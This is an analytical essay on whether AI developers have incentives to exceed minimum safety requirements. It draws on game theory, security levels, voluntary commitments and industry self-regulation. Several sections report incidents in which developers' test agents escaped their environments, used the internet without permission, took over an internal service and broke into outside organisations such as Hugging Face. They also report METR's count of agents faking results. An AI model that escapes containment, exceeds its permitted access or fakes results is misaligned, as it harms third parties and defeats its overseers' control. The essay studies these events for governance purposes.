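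This also means that much of the evidence against dominance comes from before the laws existed. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, when most of the world had no law requiring one. These frameworks show that developers do something even when the law requires nothing, but publishing a document costs little, so the frameworks don't show how much developers spend.

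New York's law will provide a better test. If doing the minimum is the dominant strategy, we should expect developers to meet the new requirements in January 2027 and do no more. Those that already report incidents within 72 hours, or already describe their security in detail, should not need to change those practices.

### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for how well developers protect model weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer could probably stop.

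| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The EU code's minimum list of attackers covers insiders and outside groups without state backing, which roughly corresponds to SL3. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require any particular security level.

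AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, compared developers' 2025 policies with this scale. Google DeepMind's policy recommended but did not require levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do, and reserved SL4 for models that could carry out AI research with almost no human involvement. OpenAI's "High" standard was too vague to place with confidence, though its themes resembled SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI had not yet defined its higher "Critical" standard.

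Anthropic reported that it had implemented a standard called ASL-3, which should stop most attackers. The standard did not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or employees who can request access to systems that process the weights. AI Lab Watch considers the last exclusion dubious because it may apply to many employees and because an outsider can often hack an employee's account. RAND's SL3 covers attacks by insiders, so ASL-3 appears to fall short of it in that respect.

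Anthropic added the exclusion for these insiders at the last minute. AI Lab Watch presumes the company had to meet the standard by then and could not meet the older version. If that is right, the company changed its promise when keeping it became difficult. A developer can do the same under SB 53 if it publishes and explains the change.

None of the three companies planned for SL5. AI Lab Watch argues that it would slow development so much that a company adopting it alone would become less competitive. It might also take a couple of years to put in place, so a company would have to start before it needed SL5. Anthropic said that its next standard, ASL-4, would protect weights from state-level adversaries, but had not specified how.

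These plans resemble the earlier example with two measures, where each firm always buys the cheap one and never the expensive one. AI developers plan to go well beyond the American legal minimum, but they do not plan to adopt the most expensive protection. So doing only the minimum is probably not a dominant strategy for the leading developers, though refusing to adopt SL5 unilaterally might be.

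A company's plan does not guarantee that the required security will be in place when its model reaches the relevant capability. AI Lab Watch expects companies to break their current policies.

### What independent reviewers found

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on promises they had made from 2023 onwards. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric and applied it to each company's public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. On the promise to protect model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

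The low scores for weight security do not prove that security was weak, because a company may guard its weights carefully and say nothing about it. As with the hidden LoJack devices in cars, secrecy may even help everyone. But secrecy also prevents rivals from checking that the company has kept its promise. AI Lab Watch points out that a developer cannot easily demonstrate its security, so its competitors may reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. In a coordination game, that suspicion could be enough to keep every developer's security low.

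The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked outside experts to grade eight companies for the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five received a D or D−. The index covers safety practices in general, and the grades depend partly on what companies disclose.

The scores vary a great deal in both studies. If doing the minimum were the dominant strategy for every developer, they should all look equally careless. The variation fits better with an industry in which doing the minimum is dominant for only some firms, perhaps because the leaders have more valuable weights and better-known names to protect. In a later RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) similarly expect security to be uneven when developers rely on market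 forces.

### Promises that depend on rivals

All three 2025 policies that AI Lab Watch examined allowed weaker safeguards if other developers did not protect their models, though the companies gave different reasons.

Anthropic wrote in its policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to build a dangerous model without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. The neighbours in Conitzer's flammable duplex reason the same way. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

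Google DeepMind described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if all relevant developers did something similar. Whether it adopts the measures itself might depend on whether the other developers do. This condition would make sense if the firm with the weakest security determined the risk.

OpenAI set stricter conditions. It would first have to confirm that another developer had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It could then reduce its own safeguards only if it judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announced the change, and stayed more protective than the other developer. The last condition should prevent the kind of race in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each team wants to be slightly less safe than the other.

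If doing the minimum were a firm's dominant strategy, it would gain nothing by keeping any of these promises, conditional or not. The clauses are therefore some evidence for the coordination reading. But a company that expected to break its promise anyway might also include such a clause as an excuse, and it would be hard for outsiders to tell which motive it had.

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its policy by dropping a unilateral pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. This counts against the idea that extra protection is always in a developer's own interest, because Anthropic said its choice depended on its rivals. Dropping the pledge is also what a company in a prisoner's dilemma would do once it realised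 that nobody had followed its example.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about the same problem. The full text appears in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

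The letter shows that many insiders think companies are unlikely to slow down alone. It does not say whether companies would slow down if they could be sure their rivals would too, or whether each would still be tempted to cheat. The tools it calls for would be useful in either case.

Events in September 2026 give better evidence that one company's choice can affect another's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the company committed to letting independent evaluators work inside it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support for the essay's proposals. OpenAI also made the same commitment on evaluators.

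The companies have only partly kept this promise. Zvi reports that they are giving evaluators less than the full employee-like access they offered, partly to protect their intellectual property. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, such access at Anthropic. But it notes that the companies decide whether to let outside evaluators in. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a November report on how fast the company was progressing. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence because it could have helped competitors.

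OpenAI's response therefore fits a coordination game over what companies promise better than one over what they deliver. A company gives up little by promising access, and one that refused might have looked bad by comparison. Whether companies grant full access would be a more convincing test, since doing so could expose trade secrets.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how closely its aims match those the developer intended. No incident had prompted the decision.

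No law required the delay, and Amodei did not make it conditional on rivals doing the same. The delay therefore contradicts the claim that a developer never gains, in its own judgment, from exceeding the minimum. How strongly it contradicts that claim depends on what Anthropic gave up.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used, estimated that the postponement would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate is so low because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its other research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

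Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks if the company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Research slows so little because the company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates come from the same AI Futures Project model, so the two sets of estimates do not confirm each other.

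Lifland's figure of two or three days for the training delay concerns the arrival of dangerous capabilities, while Amodei was writing about Anthropic's position in a commercial race. A model that goes on sale six weeks late could lose customers even if it has almost no effect on the pace of AI research. So the figure doesn't show that going beyond the minimum set Anthropic back so little that even a self-interested firm should have done it. It also leaves out the better security that the delay was meant to provide, so we can't use it to judge whether the delay was worthwhile.

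Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running its models to safety projects, including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If each employee costs $1 million a year, which is only an assumption, the company has redirected $100 million of labour a year. That would be a large sum to spend on work that no law requires, though some of the work may also make the models more useful.

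Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of "more than a month" in a securities filing on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. The filing makes the claim of a delay more credible, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

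Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, so there was no clear sign that investors saw it as harmful to the company. But index funds also had to buy the stock that day, and Tech Trenches therefore does not attribute the rise to the essay.

Anthropic gave up a promise to stop unilaterally in February, so its unilateral delay nine months later looks odd. By Amodei's account, it had also held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months. A company might well behave like this if it were willing to take some precautions that set it back, but wanted to decide case by case rather than be bound by a rule that its rivals did not share.

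### Other reasons to exceed the minimum

A developer may exceed the minimum for reasons that have little to do with protecting the public. Model weights are a valuable trade secret, so the company would want to guard them even if their theft could hurt nobody else. A developer with this motive would protect well against theft but put much less effort into preventing misuse or reporting incidents. The same motive also explains why Anthropic would limit what evaluators can see or publish.

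Business customers give developers a reason to prevent errors that embarrass those customers or cost them money, as in Tsoy's market for chatbots. These customers may also want assurance that their own data is safe. Legal risk is another motive. According to Mondaq, an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm under one of California's new laws, so a developer might pay for a voluntary audit.

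Recruitment may matter even more in an industry where a small number of researchers can choose their employer. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. If so, one developer's improvement makes it harder for rivals to recruit while doing only the minimum, and they may improve too without any agreement.

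This account comes from a chief executive who has an interest in believing it. Zvi adds that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much its safety practices influenced them, which would give other companies a false impression. Safety practices also help recruitment only if applicants can see them, as they can with a published policy or a training delay. An applicant is unlikely to choose an employer for the way it configures its servers.

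Reputation has the same limitation. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when favourable attention was especially valuable. But it had started the delay earlier, and it warned investors in its securities filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A desire for publicity alone does not explain the earlier start or the warning well.

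Some executives may believe that the danger is real and be willing to lose money to reduce it. Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes does not.

Economists can include a developer's concern for strangers in its payoffs, since a developer that cares about them loses something when they are hurt. But if every costly precaution is taken as proof that the developer valued it, no evidence could count against the theory that developers do only the minimum. The theory is testable only if payoffs are limited to money and market position. On those terms, Anthropic's conduct is evidence against it, at least for one company and some precautions.

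A company's motive for protecting its models affects what could make it stop. It will probably keep guarding its weights as long as they are worth stealing. But it may stop paying for protection against misuse if a new chief executive cares less about the victims, or if it falls too far behind its competitors to accept the delay that protection causes.

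## Estimating the effect on incidents

A developer that skips a precaution raises only its own risk of failure, but the public is exposed to failures at every developer. Suppose six developers do only the minimum on security, and each has a 20 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six avoid a serious failure that year is 0.8 to the sixth power, or 26 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 74 per cent. The table shows how this chance falls as firms adopt protection that removes their risk entirely.

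| Firms that protect fully | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 67% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0% | 0 |

The first firm to protect itself lowers the yearly chance of at least one failure among the six firms by 7 percentage points, while the last lowers it by 20. The first firm's protection keeps the year free of failures only if the other five all avoid one, and the chance of that is 33 per cent.

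Each careful firm lowers the average number of failures by 0.2, so one careful firm prevents a sixth of them. If each failure hurts different people, the average number is the better measure, and one firm's care makes a substantial difference. The chance of at least one failure matters more when the first failure does irreversible damage or turns the public against the whole industry. When failures are rare, the two measures give nearly the same result. If each firm's risk is 1 per cent, one firm's protection lowers the chance of at least one failure from 5.9 to 4.9 per cent, also about a sixth.

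In practice, no protection is complete. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. If all six firms could only halve their risk, the chance of at least one failure would be 47 per cent, slightly lower than if three firms were perfectly protected and three did the minimum.

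### When failures share a cause

Developers use some of the same suppliers and testing methods, so their failures are not fully independent. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached real systems from test environments run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same issue in one test scenario.

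Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a shared fault makes all six firms fail, and each firm has enough separate risk to bring its total to 20 per cent. Compared with six independent risks of 20 per cent, the chance of at least one failure falls from 74 to 56 per cent, because failures now tend to happen together. But the chance that all six fail rises from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 10. The average number of failures is still 1.2.

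If a firm's own precautions cannot stop the shared fault, a 10 per cent risk remains even when all six firms protect themselves. Repairing the fault would cut the average number of failures from 1.2 to 0.67. Each firm gets only a sixth of that benefit, so thoroughly inspecting a common supplier may not be worthwhile for any one firm.

### Why incidents go unreported

To estimate any of these risks, we need to know how often firms fail, but firms have reasons not to look for their failures or disclose them. If they detect half of their failures and disclose half of those, 1.2 failures a year lead to only 0.3 public reports. A firm that starts looking harder will then report more failures and seem to have become less safe.

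Suppose a firm that reports an incident loses 5, in embarrassment and legal risk, and its five rivals each learn something worth 2, or 10 altogether. If all six firms had an incident and reported it, each would lose 5 and gain 10 from the others' reports. Each would do better still by keeping quiet while the others reported, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Detection also suffers, because a company that finds an incident must either admit it or hide it, and it can avoid that choice by not looking. A law that punishes companies for hiding known incidents can therefore discourage them from looking.

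Airlines once had a similar problem with sharing safety warnings. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to other airlines. The American aviation regulator soon set up a confidential reporting scheme and had NASA run it, because NASA could not punish pilots. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

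In the example, the scheme works by leaving the person who files a report with little to lose. AI developers would find it harder to stay anonymous, because only a few companies build the most capable models and a detailed report could easily identify one of them.

Outside investigators also have to worry about discouraging disclosure. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, so even learning from the incident was expensive. They write that they knew their report might make developers less willing to invite investigators, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted it. They stand by their conclusions, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important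 beyond what the report notes.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. Until they do, 44 is only a lower limit, and nobody can calculate an incident rate from it.

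### Who paid for the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to a cyber test, and they advise that it need not stop |
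| 5 July | A second alarm reveals that agents have taken over an internal service |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who caused it |
| 19 July | An alarm alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |
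| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face bore much of the immediate burden. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes staff working around the clock to rebuild compromised machines and replace passwords and other credentials. The company also hired forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI repaired its own research systems, but its products and customer data were unaffected. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the incident to a new aeroplane crashing on bystanders during a test flight.

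It was unclear whether OpenAI would have to pay for this harm. The security expert Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking law depends on whether someone knowingly broke into a system. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. That figure does not measure Hugging Face's loss.

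Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion first. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. The alarm two days later also concerned OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's monitoring therefore worked best where OpenAI itself had something to lose.

OpenAI did not apply several of its safeguards to the test. It turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, and the filters would have stopped them from attempting the task. Turning the filters off therefore does not show that OpenAI was saving money.

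Monitoring, by contrast, can raise an alarm without interfering with the task. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of its models, but had concentrated on agents that wrote code for its staff rather than on research tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate probably benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff let the test continue after the alarm on 27 June.

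### What OpenAI and its rivals did next

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was tightening its controls even though this would slow its research. Four days later it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the incident, along with models derived from it. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so OpenAI lost research time but no planned sales by giving it up. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company delayed training runs for its most advanced models and was using significantly more computing power for monitoring.

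In September OpenAI made larger sacrifices. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* (Asianet Newsable) notes that Anthropic launched a new model the day the news came out. But OpenAI planned to train the same base model further for later releases, so it did not lose its whole investment.

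Hugging Face accounts for only part of this cost. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor and more likely to act without a user's permission. OpenAI had also discovered other incidents by then.

Anthropic changed its practice within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 past test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. It found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it managed to reach had previously noticed the break-ins. Anthropic promised to monitor tests continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously.

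OpenAI's disclosure therefore benefited a direct competitor and at least two other organisations, none of which paid for it. Fortune reported on 24 July that other AI executives were demanding details of the incident, while OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. The report appeared on 26 August.

OpenAI had little choice about disclosing its role, because Hugging Face had already gone public and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Anthropic could probably have kept its incidents quiet for longer, so its disclosure is better evidence that developers sometimes report when they could stay silent. But Anthropic disclosed them after OpenAI had taken most of the criticism, and its account lists several ways in which its incidents were less alarming.

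When a victim hasn't noticed an incident, it can go months without being told, as an Australian agency did for almost three. According to Infobae's *OpenAI se disculpó con Australia por el acceso no autorizado* (2026), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics service on 18 June. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing older tests because of the Hugging Face incident. It notified the agency nearly four weeks later, on 10 September, by writing to a public email address that staff checked once a day.

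OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. It said it notified Australia more slowly because it wanted to finish investigating first, and it apologised for not sharing preliminary findings sooner. That explanation is plausible, but a company that wanted to postpone embarrassment would have behaved the same way.

### Dominance, ignorance, error or haste

OpenAI monitored the July test poorly, possibly because better monitoring was not worth the cost to the company. It may also have underestimated the danger, made a mistake or been in a hurry. Its internal records and its behaviour after the incident would differ depending on the reason.

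| Explanation | Records from before the incident | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum was dominant | Managers understood the risk and decided that extra protection would cost the company more than it saved | Precautions fade when public attention does |
| Ignorance | Managers thought the risk was much lower than it was | Precautions last, even without a penalty |
| Error | Staff did less than the company's own rules required | The company enforces its rules or makes them clearer |
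| Haste | Managers skipped checks to meet a deadline or keep up with a rival | Precautions slip when the next deadline approaches |

The incident is weak evidence that doing the minimum was a dominant strategy, partly because OpenAI was probably doing more than the minimum. American law set no specific standard for isolating a test, but OpenAI had restricted the models' internet access and installed alarms. These measures were more than it was required to do, unless it had promised them in its own safety framework.

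The evidence of ignorance is better. OpenAI's report explains that the leaders who handled the alarm on 5 July did not understand the significance of what the agents had been doing. Other people at the company had noticed unauthorised internet access in May, but the company did not get that information to the people who needed it. Zvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* points to repeated warnings and earlier escapes, and blames a total failure of both supervision and the models' training.

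Poor communication might result from weak incentives. If a break-in at another company had threatened to cost OpenAI as much as a theft of its own weights, it might have paid someone to connect the warnings. Minutes and budgets from the spring would help to show whether incentives were the cause. They would support the economic explanation if they showed that OpenAI rejected a proposal to monitor every test after comparing its cost with the company's own estimated losses. If nobody made such a proposal, ignorance would be more likely.

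Haste could explain why OpenAI resumed tests two days after staff discovered a serious compromise. The main model was not meant for release, so OpenAI cannot have been rushing to launch it, but the company may have wanted to keep its research moving. Records of who approved the restart, and what they were trying to finish, would be more informative than the dates alone.

Anthropic's incidents look more like error. The company and Irregular misunderstood each other about whether the test environment had internet access, and neither checked. Anthropic then changed its practice without having suffered a loss. If it had already known the risk and decided checking was not worthwhile, news of OpenAI's failure should have made little difference. But the news also made it more embarrassing to be caught with undiscovered incidents, so Anthropic's incentives may have changed along with its beliefs.

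Comparing developers with organisations that have no models to sell would also help. Anthropic mentions an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in its testing of Claude Mythos 5. If such bodies made the same mistakes as often as companies, commercial pressure would be a less convincing explanation for them.

### Whether incidents correct the problem

An incident can make protection more attractive by raising the loss a firm expects from the next one. In Kunreuther and Heal's two-firm example, protection costs 240, but each firm's expected loss from its own failures, pL, is only 200, so doing the minimum is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other firm does. If an incident led customers and courts to punish failures more severely, raising L from 1,000 to 1,300, pL would rise to 260. The firms would then be in a coordination game, in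 which each does better to protect only if the other does. If L rose above about 1,333, protection would be dominant. A higher estimate of p, the chance of failure, would have a similar effect.

Some of this seems to have happened in 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general, who was already suing OpenAI, asked a court to stop the company from releasing new models without outside safety checks. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the industry, and leading developers promised to accept external auditors. Other developers therefore had more to lose from a future failure, even if they had played no part in OpenAI's failure.

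The correction still came late. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May but made its most expensive changes only after a public incident, and it made further changes in September after more failures. Precautions taken after an incident don't help the people it has already harmed, and they may weaken if L falls again as customers and politicians lose interest.

Public anger can also discourage reporting. Zvi warns against punishing companies for what they disclose, because the public needs them to be better off sharing information than hiding it. Penalties for failures encourage precautions, but they also encourage companies to hide failures if only those that report them are penalized.

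The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would not have closed this gap. The bill would require reports only of certain severe events that happen outside structured testing, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains, and the July break-in happened during a test.

When disasters are very rare, firms learn almost nothing about the risk from experience in time to act on it. Suppose each of six developers has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The chance that none of them causes one in ten years is 94 per cent. If the risk were ten times smaller, that chance would be 99 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore do little to distinguish the two risks, and a firm can easily believe in the smaller one if it wants to.

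Even a firm that knows the risk may do too little to reduce it, because the firm cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion and destroy a company worth $1 trillion. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is $10 billion for the world but only $1 billion for the company. The company would refuse to pay $3 billion a year to remove the risk, although paying would leave society $7 billion a year better off.

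Smaller incidents can give earlier warning, and OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in as a "warning shot". But such incidents reveal only dangers with the same causes. Better isolation of test environments, for example, may do little to stop an employee from copying model weights. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights and kept quiet, there might be no visible incident to learn from until someone used the model to cause harm.

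## Learning from self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and finance

An industry can try to change its members' incentives before a disaster happens. American chemical manufacturers, nuclear utilities and stockbrokers have all set up bodies to do this, but the bodies' powers differ greatly.

### What an industry body has to do

To change a firm's best choice, an industry body has to set a standard above the required minimum, find out which firms meet it, and make falling short cost a firm more than it saves. The penalty must be larger when inspectors catch a smaller share of violations. In Kunreuther and Heal's two-firm example, where protection costs 240, a penalty above 40 is enough if inspectors catch every violation. If they caught only one in four, the penalty would have to be above 160.

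A voluntary body can't keep raising penalties to make up for poor inspection, because a member can resign rather than pay more than membership is worth to it.

At a cost of 185, each firm wants to match the other, so the body needs only inspections that both firms trust. The body is unlikely to set the standard at all if the cost is 300, because its members would vote against it.

Kunreuther and Heal describe how an association could impose a loss without fining anyone. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) could require its members to check all bags, and each member could refuse bags transferred from airlines that did not comply. IATA's members already refused to honour tickets from outside airlines that did not follow its rules on fares. Passengers might also avoid airlines without IATA's approval. Even without an association, protected airlines could announce which competitors'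 passengers and bags they would no longer accept.

An airline can credibly threaten to refuse bags from an unprotected airline because doing so also protects itself. Suppose protection costs 240, and airline A has it but airline B does not. A expects to lose 100 from bombs in B's bags, so it gains by refusing them if B's transfers are worth less than 100 to it. B is 40 better off without protection, so it will then add protection if the business it loses is worth more than 40. The threat works only between firms that do business with each other, and AI developers mostly compete for the same customers.

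### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all of its roughly 180 member companies had to adopt.

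Responsible Care set out more than 100 management practices but did not require specific results. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but chose their own targets. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, but there was almost no inspection. The programme had no penalties, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another.

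King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked anyway. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Of these firms, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

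Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, as were large and well-known ones. In the simplest comparison, members also improved more slowly than non-members after 1990. This second finding is weak because it loses statistical significance when King and Lenox allow for lasting differences between firms, although that stricter test relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. It is safer to conclude that they found no sign that Responsible Care made its members clean up faster.

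King and Lenox attribute this to opportunism. Membership makes companies look alike to outsiders, so a heavy polluter can join for the reputation without paying to pollute less. They also mention that members may have only looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry over the period, so Responsible Care would have looked like a great success if there had been no non-members to compare with.

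### Later studies of Responsible Care

Firms choose whether to join, so members are hard to compare with non-members. A company that expects to have trouble cutting pollution may join to get help, which will make the programme look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* by predicting a plant's membership partly from the characteristics of its owner's other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, but would not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make it much cheaper to reduce pollution in Louisiana.

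Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of reductions.

The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership cut accidents by 69 per cent, or about three a year per 100 plants. A second method, which matches members with similar non-members, gives an effect less than a quarter as large, but even this smaller effect would save $180 million a year.

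These results make sense if companies follow the parts of a code that benefit them. An explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its production, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Responsible Care may have taught companies how to avoid accidents they already wanted to prevent, without giving them a reason to spend money on cleaner air.

Responsible Care later added outside inspection. Peer review began in 1996, but it was not an audit and did not look for violations of the law. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that in 1998 a consumer group telephoned members' plants to ask for information that the programme required them to share, and only a quarter were willing and able to provide it. From 2005, members had to have independent certifiers check their management systems and had to renew the certificate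 every three years.

Certification made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' emissions with those of other plants before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no significant effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Certification may still have had an effect too small for these methods to detect. But the certifiers checked whether companies had the right procedures, and a company with excellent procedures can still choose an unambitious target.

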